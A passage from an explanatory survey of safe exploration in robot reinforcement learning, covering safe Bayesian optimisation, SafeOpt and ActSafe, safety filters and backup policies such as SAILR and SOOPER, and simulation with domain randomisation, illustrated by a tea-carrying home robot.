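where *r* is the distance between the settings divided by a number called the *length scale*. After one exact measurement, the band at another setting shrinks to √(1 − ρ²) of its original width. With their length scale of 0.05, it shrinks to 31% at a distance of 0.01, but only to 88% at a distance of 0.05. If they had chosen a length scale of 0.5, the band at a distance of 0.05 would have shrunk to 16%. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the designers' assumption.

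### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

*SafeOpt*, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method of this kind. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the original version, which for the tea robot would work as follows:

1. Engineers supply a gain that they know to be safe, and the robot tests it.
2. The program updates the Gaussian process and works out the lower and upper edges of the band, ℓ(*x*) and *u*(*x*), for every gain *x*.
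3. It certifies a new gain *x*′ if some gain *x* in the safe set satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L*|*x* − *x*′| ≥ 0, where *L* is the most that the margin can change per unit of gain.
4. It picks out the certified gains that are worth testing. These are the gains that could turn out to be the best, and the gains where a good result would certify new ones.
5. The robot tests whichever of these has the widest band, and the program goes back to step 2.

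Suppose the lower edge of the band at a gain of 1.0 is 0.6, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of gain. It would take a change of 0.3 to use up the margin, so the program certifies gains from 0.7 to 1.3. The robot might then move upward like this:

| Gain tested | Lower edge of the margin | Highest certified gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.55 |

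The steps get shorter as the margin gets smaller, so the robot slows down as it approaches the gains that spill tea.

All of this depends on the value chosen for *L*. If the margin can actually change by 4 per unit of gain, the first test justifies only gains from 0.85 to 1.15. At 1.3 the margin could be 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, which means a spill. SafeOpt makes such an error more dangerous because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note, the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. The robot therefore tends to test the gains that too low a value of *L* has wrongly certified as safe. Engineers could assume a rate of 20 to be careful, but the first test would then certify only gains from 0.97 to 1.03, and a program that considered gains in steps of 0.05 would have nothing new to try.

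A set that grows in small steps also cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. If gains between 1.6 and 1.8 spill tea, but a gain of 2.0 holds the cup steadier than any gain below 1.6, the robot will never discover the better setting. SafeOpt can find only the best setting it can reach safely.

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two controller gains for moving the drone one metre sideways, and scored each five-second trial on tracking error and control effort. They treated a score below a threshold as unsafe, because an unstable drone usually scores much worse than a stable one. The threshold had to be below the starting controller's score, because without a margin SafeOpt couldn't certify any neighbouring gains as safe.

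The researchers deliberately included some pairs of gains that were certain to crash the drone among the 10,000 candidates. In 30 trials, the program found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and it never tried a pair that scored below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with an unstable pair, because its uncertainty was greatest there. This is good evidence that the idea can work on hardware, although 30 trials on one drone could easily miss a failure that happens once in a hundred trials.

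Their version of SafeOpt had no separate limit *L*. It certified a pair of gains if the lower edge of the band, two standard deviations below the prediction, was above the threshold. The drone's safety therefore depended entirely on the length scale and the width of the band.

### A safe place also needs a safe way back

SafeOpt can test any certified gain next, whatever gain it tested last. To reach a new place, however, a robot exploring a flat has to travel through the places in between, and it has to be able to leave again. Suppose the sitting room is one step lower than the hall, and the robot can climb down the step but not up it. The sitting room floor is dry and level, so the robot can stand there safely. But if the only other way out is a wet ramp, the robot may have no safe way to leave.

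Moldovan and Abbeel's rule about getting home was meant to prevent this. SafeMDP, the method in the 2016 paper *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined a similar requirement with a growing safe set. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a recent version of the rule. A new place joins the safe set only if it meets three conditions:

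- Measurements at places already in the safe set, together with a known *L*, certify that the new place is safe.
- The robot can reach it in one move from the current safe set.
- The robot can get back to the current safe set by passing only through certified places.

The sitting room therefore stays out of bounds until the program has certified the ramp, which it may be able to do from measurements at the top. The robot looks for places in the safe set that lie next to uncertified but possibly safe ones, and goes to the one with the widest error band. Once all the bands in the safe set are narrow enough, it stops exploring to learn what is safe and starts collecting reward.

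Murali and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly where each move will take it and has to learn only which places are safe and rewarding. That may be reasonable for a slow rover with a good map, but a two-legged robot on a wet ramp can't be sure where its foot will end up.

### ActSafe learns how the robot moves

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, tackle this problem with a program that learns to predict the robot's next state from its present state and action. The prediction again has an error band, and many different models of the robot fit inside it. In one model the foot may grip the ramp, and in another it may slide. The practical version of ActSafe allows a policy π only if

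max_*f* *E*[*C* | π, *f*] ≤ *d*

where *f* ranges over all the models inside the band, and *C* and *d* are again the cost of a run and the safety budget. If even one plausible model predicts too much cost, the robot doesn't use the policy.

ActSafe starts with policies known to be safe. For a set number of episodes, it ignores the task's reward and chooses the allowed policy that should take the robot through the states where its predictions are least certain. The new data reduce this uncertainty and rule out some of the models that predict more danger, so more policies pass the safety test. ActSafe then switches to earning reward. Exploring first matters because the best policy may lie outside the original safe set, and a robot that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

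A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within budget, and that the robot finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. Finding that policy may take an enormous number of episodes. In the proof, the number grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

The simulated results were much better than that bound suggests. In experiments by As and colleagues, ActSafe used Gaussian processes to learn about a pendulum and about a pole balanced on a cart, with ten episodes of exploration, and incurred no safety cost while learning. A version that trusted the average prediction and ignored the band did incur safety costs, which is strong evidence that the caution came from the band. However, ActSafe ended up with less reward than the unsafe methods.

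Learning from camera images was harder. In ActSafe, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as the error band. Untrained networks cannot predict danger, so the robot first collected 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement. This was less than 5% of all the data, and ActSafe afterwards exceeded its budget far less than the methods they compared it with. But at ten decisions per second, those steps would take more than five and a half hours, and for the tea robot that is when the woman would most need protection.

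### A policy must be safe in every sampled model

Checking a policy against every plausible model is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many. Programs such as ActSafe use approximations that the proofs don't cover. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a limited number of complete models at random from the Gaussian process. Each is one detailed guess about how the robot moves. The program simulates a policy in all of them, and the robot may use it only if the expected cost is low enough in every one.

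This works if at least one sample is close to the truth. A policy that is safe in that sample will be nearly safe on the real robot, and the program covers the remaining difference by lowering the budget slightly. After each episode, the program also adjusts the samples to fit inside the latest error band. Vignola and colleagues proved that the following number of samples, *M*, is enough:

*M* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−*D*(*B*²/2 + φ)))

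*D* is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, *B* limits how much the real robot can differ from the starting model, and δ is the accepted chance that no sample is close enough. φ is never negative, and it grows as the required match gets closer. With *D* = 7, *B* = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 3.6 million samples even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues got good results with 30 samples in their simulations, so far fewer can be enough in practice, but the proof does not guarantee safety with so few.

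The method also differs from ActSafe in that the robot pursues reward from the start. Each policy must still be expected to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy meets this minimum, the robot uses it. When no safe policy can meet it, the robot has little left to learn and stops exploring.

In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, each repeated five times, the robot stayed within budget in every episode and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model went over budget in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tried three ways of drawing the samples. Two never exceeded the budget, and the third exceeded it only in the cart-pole task, by about 0.03 on average in the worst test runs, against a budget of 1.5.

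They then tested a neural-network version on a real race car, using the same kind of tyre course as Wendl and colleagues. The car made 60 decisions per second, and delays in its sensors and motors made it hard to control. The researchers first used a safe but mediocre policy to collect 25,000 steps of real driving, or about seven minutes. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. Each policy had to be acceptable under five neural-network models. The car earned more reward than the original policy and kept its average cost within budget throughout, whereas a version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs.

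The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit on it allowed the car to brush against the tyres. This limit again applied only to the *expected* cost of a run, and somebody had to put the car back at the start after each episode. The researchers say that their proofs don't cover the neural-network version, so the support for using it comes from experiments like this one.

### The safe start and the number of settings

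The seven minutes of safe driving were essential. Vignola and colleagues write of the race car, "Having no prior knowledge would make this task ill-posed." A problem is ill-posed if the available information isn't enough to determine an answer, as with the choice between two identical doors in the Heaven or Hell problem.

The theory in Vignola and colleagues' paper requires at least one policy that stays below the budget, with some room to spare, in every model the designers initially consider possible. One safe run isn't enough to establish this. Those models must also include the true one. If the designers assumed a dry floor, a policy could pass every check and still fail on a wet floor.

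SafeOpt is also hard to use with many parameters, because it compares combinations of their values on a grid. The drone's grid had 100 values for each of two gains, or 10,000 pairs. With six gains, the same spacing would give a trillion combinations. Wendl and colleagues describe methods like SafeOpt as limited to a few parameters, while a neural-network policy can have millions. ActSafe and the sampling method avoid listing every policy, because they learn one model of the robot and use it to evaluate any policy the program proposes. But they need a good model of how the whole robot moves, which may be much harder to learn than how one score depends on two gains.

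### When nobody knows the constants

Even with a safe start and only a few settings, somebody has to supply numbers for smoothness and noise. The standard theory sets the half-width of the error band at β times the Gaussian process's standard deviation, where

β = *B* + a term for noise and the amount of data

Here *B* is an upper limit on the unknown function's *norm* in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the family of functions that the kernel can represent. The norm gets larger as the function becomes taller or more jagged. For the tea robot, engineers would need to know such a limit for the curve relating gain to safety margin before they had measured the curve.

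Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can't derive this limit from ordinary knowledge of a machine. To their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt had instead used a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, as the drone experiment did. The proof of safety then no longer applies, because two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases at a single setting, while safe exploration requires the whole curve to stay inside the band throughout all the tests.

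To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With β = 2, the true function left the band in 27% of cases on average. The rate varied so widely between functions that it must have been above 50% for some and below 7% for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one random function, and it tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. They had given the program a correct value of *L*, so the band caused these failures. A rule of thumb that works on one drone may therefore fail badly on another machine.

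Fiedler and colleagues propose a safety check that uses *L* and a limit on the measurement error, but not *B*. If the robot measures a margin of 0.7 and the error is never more than 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6, and the robot can use that margin and *L* to work out which neighbouring settings are safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose the next test, so a badly chosen kernel can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe setting to be judged safe. In simulations the method was safe and performed better than existing methods on several kinds of function.

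*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) objects that *L* is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm, although an engineer can at least picture it as a rate of change. The rate can be extreme near the point where a controller becomes unstable. In the paper's example, a system's distance from its resting point is multiplied by *a* at each step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks almost to nothing if *a* is 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if *a* is 1.0001.

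Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating the constants from data is circular, because the tests that supply the data already have to be safe. Guessing them can also cause problems. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit on the norm that is too high makes exploration overcautious, and one that is too low may make it unsafe. That paper proposed estimating the norm as the data came in, and Tokmak and colleagues developed the idea into a method with a proof of safety.

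Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards at most about 8% of the functions, starting with those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as its limit. A separate estimate from a neural network can make the limit more cautious. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the limit was too low only twice. The program also makes separate estimates for small regions around the settings it has tested, so that a steep drop elsewhere doesn't make it more cautious there.

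Tokmak and colleagues compared this method with SafeOpt on six simulated machines with pre-trained policies. They changed the simulations, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander, and had both methods learn a correction to each of the machine's actions by tuning between one and eight numbers. Their method stayed safe and increased the reward in all six tasks. SafeOpt often became unsafe with a low guess for the norm, and some of its landers crashed. With a high guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On a real pendulum, their method tuned two controller settings in 30 trials, all of them safe.

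This is better than guessing, but the proof assumes that the true function comes from the same random source as the 1,000 artificial ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produces functions in nature. Even if the assumption holds, the settings in their experiments guarantee, with 99% confidence, only an 89% chance that every test is safe. An 11% chance of an unsafe test may be acceptable for a pendulum on a bench, but not for a robot holding boiling tea above someone's lap.

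More recent methods still require known constants. Wendl and colleagues' method, which switches to a trusted policy when costs may get too high, assumes known limits on smoothness. Murali and colleagues drop the limit on the norm but still need *L*, and their main contribution is to reduce the computation. Standard Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computation by about eight. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few stored totals, so an update takes the same time however much data the robot already has.

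They tested the method on artificial grids and on real terrain data from Mars. It found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without entering an unsafe one. The shorter running time could matter a great deal for a robot with a small onboard computer, but it doesn't help anybody choose *L*. If the program used a rate of 2 for the tea robot's arm when the true rate was 4, it would still certify a gain of 1.3.

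## Backup policies and safety filters

SafeOpt and similar methods determine which behaviours a robot may try before it tries them. A *safety filter* instead lets the learner propose any command and checks each command just before it reaches the motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. The replacement often comes from a *backup policy*, a cautious policy that engineers already trust.

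A robot that learns continuously has no fixed policy for safety testers to test. Filters help because a filter can stay the same while the policy changes, and if it works, it limits every policy the robot uses.

A safety filter has to check the consequences of an action well beyond the next moment. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. For example, a robot running towards the stairs may already be unable to stop in time while it is still on the landing. Filters differ mainly in how they work out which states make disaster unavoidable.

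### Shields built from logical rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built filters called *shields* from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at each moment. A rule can be as simple as "the water level in the tank never falls below one litre", or it can involve timing, as in "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

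Engineers have to supply the rules and an *abstraction*, a simplified description of how the world can respond to the robot. The abstraction can leave out many details, but it must include every real possibility that could lead to a broken rule. A program then treats safety as a game in which the robot's surroundings always make the worst move the abstraction allows. It marks the states that break a rule, then repeatedly marks any state from which the surroundings could force the robot into a marked state, until there are none left to mark. The shield blocks any action that could take the robot into a marked state.

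Suppose a robot moves toward the stairs in whole squares and can change its speed by one square per turn. From a speed of three, it slows to two, one and then zero, covering three more squares. If the floor may be wet, the robot could travel one extra square on each of the two turns it is still moving, for a total of five. The program therefore marks a speed of three with four squares left as unsafe, even though the robot could stop in time on a dry floor.

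Engineers can place a shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the learner, where it corrects only unsafe choices. Either placement would protect the epsilon-greedy robot that fell in 22% of its crossings beside the ledge, because the shield would block any random step over the edge. How hard a shield is to compute depends on the rules and the abstraction, so a shield for the stairs can leave out the robot's fingers.

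### Control barrier functions

Shields deal with separate states and actions, whereas a *control barrier function* suits smooth motion. Engineers choose a function *b*(*x*) that is positive when the state *x* is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. They also need equations for how commands change the state. At each instant, the filter computes the command closest to the learner's that satisfies

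d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α*b*(*x*)

where α is a rate that the engineers set. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If the learner's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the woman in the flat, so *b* is the distance between them minus 0.5. If she is standing still and α is 1 per second, the robot's approach speed in metres per second can be at most

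*v* ≤ distance − 0.5

The robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, but at only 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m away. If the learner proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter allows it at 2 m and cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 1 m. A robot that started 2 m away and always moved at the limit would be about 0.57 m from the woman after three seconds, and would never get as close as 0.5 m. If she walked towards the robot at 0.4 m/s, the filter would subtract her speed from the robot's limit, so at 0.6 m the robot would have to back away at 0.3 m/s.

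The calculation is quick, but the engineers have to choose a function whose limits the robot can physically meet. A robot that can slow down by only 0.5 m/s each second needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. At 2 m from the woman, it has only 1.5 m in which to stop, so the filter would allow a speed from which the robot could not stop in time.

### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

*Reachability analysis* accounts for the motors' limits from the start. Engineers supply the equations of motion, the strongest commands the motors can carry out, and the worst disturbances they expect. A program then computes, for every state, the smallest safety margin the robot would have if it did everything it could to stay safe from then on. If that margin is positive, the robot can still avoid harm.

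For the robot with weak brakes, the stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in metres per second. If the woman stands still, the value is therefore

distance − 0.5 − *v*²

At 2 m the robot is safe at speeds up to about 1.22 m/s. At 0.6 m it is safe up to 0.32 m/s, about three times what the barrier function allowed. The simplest reachability filter accepts every command while the value is positive and applies the strongest correction when the value reaches zero. This restricts the learner as little as possible, but the sudden braking could spill boiling tea if the robot is carrying it.

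Computing the values can also be very hard for systems with complex dynamics and many quantities in their state, as *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes. The approach to the woman involves only distance and speed, but a humanoid with 20 joints has at least 40 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint. A table with just ten values for each quantity would need 10⁴⁰ entries.

*Predictive filters* avoid such a table by checking only the path that lies ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one for a car driven at its physical limits, which works out in real time whether a desired command can go ahead or needs changing. A common kind of predictive filter uses a backup policy:

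1. The program predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to.
2. From there, it simulates the backup policy until the robot reaches a state in which it can safely remain.
3. If the whole predicted path is safe, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise it follows the backup policy, which passed the previous check.

To build a backup-based safety filter, engineers need a model of how the robot moves, a backup policy and a known set of safe resting states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters, Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, by the set of states in which each does not override the learner. A poor backup policy makes that set smaller. For example, if the robot's only backup is to brake, the filter has to forbid situations that the robot could escape by stepping aside.

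### Recovery RL and SAILR

It is hard to write accurate equations for a robot that handles milk cartons or works from camera images. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) therefore uses data to learn both the backup policy and when to switch to it. A task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of violating a safety constraint exceeds a threshold. The robot first learns about danger from recorded violations, which the researchers produced deliberately, for instance by steering it into the nearest obstacle.

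The researchers scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles, it was three times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the violations that remained happened when the recovery policy was already in control, so the robot had detected the danger but failed to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor at that point instead. They did not prove any limit on how often violations would occur.

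Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, did prove a limit for a method called SAILR. Let *D*(*s*, *a*) be the estimated risk of an unsafe outcome if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the backup policy μ. The backup takes over if

*D*(*s*, *a*) − *D*(*s*, μ) > η

where *D*(*s*, μ) is the risk if the backup acts immediately. Suppose the risk of a fall is 2% with the backup and 5% with the learner's action. If η is 1 percentage point, the backup takes over. If the robot will almost certainly fall either way, the difference is close to zero and the learner keeps control, since the backup would be no help.

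If the estimates are sound, the final policy is nearly as safe as the backup, even without the filter. The backup only has to be safe from the robot's starting state. In two simulated tasks, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimization (CPO) and two other methods.

### How SOOPER spends its safety budget

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, uses its backup policy for skill as well as protection. This *policy prior* comes from a simulator or recorded data. It may earn little reward, but it must stay within the safety budget in every model of the robot that the designers initially consider possible.

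Before each action, the program makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come:

*F*(*s*, *a*) = E[Σ_*t* γ^*t* (*c*ₜ + λσₜ)]

The forecast assumes that the robot takes the learner's proposed action *a* and then follows the prior. *c*ₜ is the cost at each step, σₜ measures how uncertain the learned model is there, and λ sets how much that uncertainty adds to the forecast. The learner keeps control only if

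cost so far + forecast < safety budget

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 6, and there is no discounting. If the forecast is 3, the total is 9 and the learner can continue. If the forecast is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the prior takes over. Suppose the 4.5 consists of 2.5 for expected cost and 2 for uncertainty. If new data later reduce the uncertainty part to 0.5, the forecast falls to 3 and the robot may take the action it previously had to avoid.

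The rule reserves enough of the budget for the prior to finish the episode. If the filter switched to the prior only after the robot had used the whole budget of 10, the switch would come too late, because even a cautious policy may incur some cost on the way to safety.

Between episodes, the learner practises in a model of the world trained on the robot's experience, where dangerous plans do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from that point. Suppose a plan would earn 50 if uninterrupted, but it triggers the prior after earning 5, and the prior is estimated to earn another 20. The plan's total is then 25, so the learner comes to prefer a plan that earns 35 without triggering the prior.

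The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it explores while it pursues the task. ActSafe, by contrast, ignores the task during its first episodes. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode and learning regret is sublinear.

However, the proof requires a very large λ. With a discount factor of 0.99, four quantities in the state and plausible values for the other constants (a maximum cost of 1 per step, an error band two standard deviations wide on each side, and noise of 0.1), λ would be 5,940. Uncertainty adding up to 0.002 over an episode would then exceed the budget of 10. When the researchers varied λ in one simulated task, higher values kept the robot within budget more consistently without much loss of reward.

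### SOOPER against its rivals

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual on five simulated tasks, and only SOOPER always stayed within budget. CRPO and Primal-Dual do not guarantee safety during learning. Wendl and colleagues started all four methods from the same prior on each task and repeated every experiment five times. On each task, SOOPER also earned about as much reward as any rival that stayed within budget, or more.

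The benefit of further learning varied by task. Across the four methods, the final reward was roughly two to four times the prior's in a crowded navigation task, about one and a half times the prior's in a car task, and about the same as the prior's for a walking humanoid.

The researchers then made the tests harder. In one, the learner saw only three small greyscale images of a cart and had to swing up the pole attached to it. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget throughout, according to the project page by Wendl and colleagues. In another, the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within budget without losing performance.

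To test what a skilled prior adds, the researchers halved the radius of a navigation target from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SAILR, whose handwritten backup only braked, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior could already reach the larger target. Versions that had to learn the task from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes.

On the real race car, SOOPER started with a prior from a physics simulator and roughly doubled its reward while staying within budget, on average over five repetitions. The car also improved safely when the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. These are some of the strongest hardware results for safe exploration, but the episodes were short and each was followed by a reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, and a robot in a flat would have to learn that way from the start.

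### A missed person or a wrong model

Every filter depends on the information it receives. If the robot's camera misses the woman behind an armchair, the barrier function sets no limit on how fast the robot can approach her. If the robot detects her but measures her distance as 0.6 m when it is really 0.4 m, the filter lets the robot move closer even though it is already too close. If the measurement is 0.2 seconds old and the robot is moving toward her at 1.5 m/s, the robot is 30 cm closer than measured.

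*Physical AI* says a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error limits, corrections that the robot can physically make, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. Engineers can design the filter to allow for known errors. If the error could be as large as 0.2 m, for example, they could keep the robot's measured distance from the woman at or above 0.7 m.

No such margin protects a person the robot has not detected. In Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit describes homes with children, pets, half-hidden objects and people who move unpredictably, and argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake earlier in its decision-making. The problem of hidden people is real, though iMerit sells data services and so has an interest in saying that robots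 need more data. Engineers could have the filter treat unseen space as occupied. With an armchair 1 m away, the robot would then slow to 0.5 m/s in case somebody was behind the chair, and in a cluttered flat it might rarely go faster.

### Robots that have no safe stop

Backup policies are simplest for machines that can safely stop. In one of SAILR's tests, the backup slowed the robot to a halt. But a two-legged robot has to keep moving to stay balanced. Suppose its centre of mass is 1 m above the floor and 2 cm out of balance when it stops correcting itself. If it falls like a simple pole, it will be about 23 cm out of balance a second later, too far to recover without taking a step. Cutting the power could make the robot fall on the woman and spill its boiling tea on her.

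Some theoretical work assumes this problem does not arise. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method, MASE, for relying on an "emergency stop" that can effectively stop time in any state.

A better backup for a legged robot would be a controlled manoeuvre, such as finishing the step, putting both feet down and lowering the cup. The filter would have to intervene while there was still time to complete it. If the manoeuvre took 1.5 seconds and the woman walked at 1 m/s, she could end up anywhere within 1.5 m of where she started, and the filter would have to allow for all of those positions. *Physical AI* adds that engineers need to justify the region from which the robot can recover, allow for delays in sensing and switching, and set rules for returning control to the learner without constantly switching back and forth.

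SOOPER's humanoid results do not show that such a manoeuvre would work. The cost in that simulated task counted joints that moved beyond their limits, so a policy could stay within the budget even if the robot fell over.

### Learners that lean on the filter

A filter can keep a robot safe during training without the robot's policy becoming safe. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. One filter used a simple rule based on the height predicted after the next action. With this filter, the robot had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the filter.

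They think the rule probably blocked every available action in some states, leaving the learner no safe alternative to learn. Filters that checked several steps ahead avoided the problem, and the policies trained with them were consistently safe when run without a filter.

The way the program records an intervention also affects what the robot learns. Suppose the learner proposes a lunge for the cup and the backup moves the arm away instead. If the program records only the backup's movement, the learner gets no data on what happens when it proposes a lunge, so it may keep proposing one. Recovery RL therefore records the result under the action the learner proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL rarely completed its task without this step.

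But if the backup often earns reward when it rescues the robot, the learner may still come to rely on it. SAILR discourages this by ending the episode at an intervention and giving a reward of −1. SOOPER also ends its simulated episodes at an intervention, but gives the prior's expected reward. Its learner used the prior less and less as training went on, while a version that didn't end episodes this way still had high costs in two tasks.

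Engineers could also leave the filter on permanently, as Alshiekh and colleagues intended for their shields. This is sensible if the robot has enough computing power to run it after delivery. It is still worth training the learner to be safe, because a policy that depends entirely on the filter offers no protection when the camera misses somebody.

### Filters that block the evidence against them

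An overly strict filter is harder to notice, because it causes no accidents. SAILR's guarantee shows what it can cost. The final policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

2*P* / (1 − γ) + ε

where *P* is the probability that the best policy would trigger the filter and ε is the error left in the learner's training. With γ = 0.99 and at most 1 point per step, the most any policy can earn is 100. If *P* is 1%, the filter accounts for a loss of at most 2 points. If *P* is 50%, the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee no longer rules out losing everything.

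The filter can also prevent the robot from collecting the data that would show the filter is too strict. A robot limited to 0.3 m/s cannot record how well it brakes from 1 m/s. Wagener and colleagues address this by refining the filter with new data during training. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, but its theory gives no conditions under which they will. In SOOPER's proof, the prior has to intervene less as the model becomes more certain, and the exploration bonus encourages the learner to reduce the model's uncertainty. Like a growing safe set, the range of permitted actions expands from what the robot already knows, so braking from 0.3 m/s may teach it enough to try 0.4 m/s.

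Filters can also adapt to people. *Safety with Agency* describes research on filters that change the conditions they guard against as the robot becomes more or less certain about a person. A robot could then pass closer to a woman who is asleep than to one who is about to stand up, but if it wrongly judged that a woman was asleep, the filter would protect her less.

More data will not correct a wrong rule. A filter that keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from the woman may stop it from handing her the tea, however well the robot learns to predict its own movements. Someone has to decide when the robot may come closer and how slowly it must then move.

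## Moving the trial and error to simulators, demonstrations and human helpers

Safe sets and filters are meant to make exploration harmless where the robot works. In practice, developers usually let the robot make its dangerous mistakes somewhere else. It can practise in a simulator, copy people who already know the task, or practise on real objects while somebody watches. Each method removes much of the danger but leaves the robot with something to learn after delivery.

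### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking anything, and it can practise much faster than a real one. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that a model from the company Skild AI played more than 140 years of simulated football before it played in the real world.

But simulators get details wrong, such as how slippery a floor is or how quickly a motor responds. Engineers usually deal with this through *domain randomisation*, which means training the robot in many versions of the simulator, each with different physical settings. If ξ stands for one version's settings, the policy π has to satisfy

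E_ξ[*C*_ξ(π)] ≤ *d*

so its cost, averaged over all the versions, must stay within the safety budget.

A policy can pass on this average and still be dangerous in one version of the simulation. Suppose the tea robot trains on ten simulated floors with a cost budget of 10. It incurs no cost on nine of them and a cost of 60 on the tenth, which is slippery. The average is 6, so the policy passes. If the floor in the woman's flat is like the tenth one, the real cost will be six times the budget. The real floor may also have a hazard that none of the ten includes, such as a loose rug.

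As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, proved a limit on how much higher the real cost can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + *D* × γ*L* / (1 − γ)

*D* is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, over the situations the policy meets in simulation. *L* is how quickly expected future cost changes as the state changes, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, *L* = 1 and *D* = 0.1, the last term is 9.9. If the policy's budget for real cost is 10, its simulated cost can then be at most 0.1. Small errors have such a large effect because each one changes the state from which the robot takes its next step.

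Nobody can measure *D* without running the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from simulators alone. At each step of training, the program computes the next state under several different settings and adds up the variances of the results. It then trains the policy with a higher cost:

training cost = ordinary cost + λ × variance

Suppose three simulators place the robot's foot 30, 31 and 32 cm ahead after a step on carpet, but 30, 40 and 50 cm ahead after a step on wet tiles. The variance on the tiles is 100 times as large, so the robot learns to avoid them or to cross them in a way with more predictable results.

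As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. With ordinary domain randomisation, both robots stayed within budget in simulation but went far over it in reality. With SPiDR, they stayed within budget in reality too. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because with ordinary domain randomisation it tended to overshoot its target. The Go1 never fell with SPiDR, but with RAMU, an earlier method for coping with inaccurate simulators, it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The tests were short, with five trials for the car and ten for the Go1, but these are still good results for policies trained only in simulation.

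The guarantee holds only if the added penalty is at least as large as the gap between the simulators and reality requires. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, their predictions match and the variance is zero. Simulators that differ only in friction would give no warning about a woman who grabs the robot's arm to steady herself. Engineers also have to choose λ, and the right value depends on the gap they couldn't measure.

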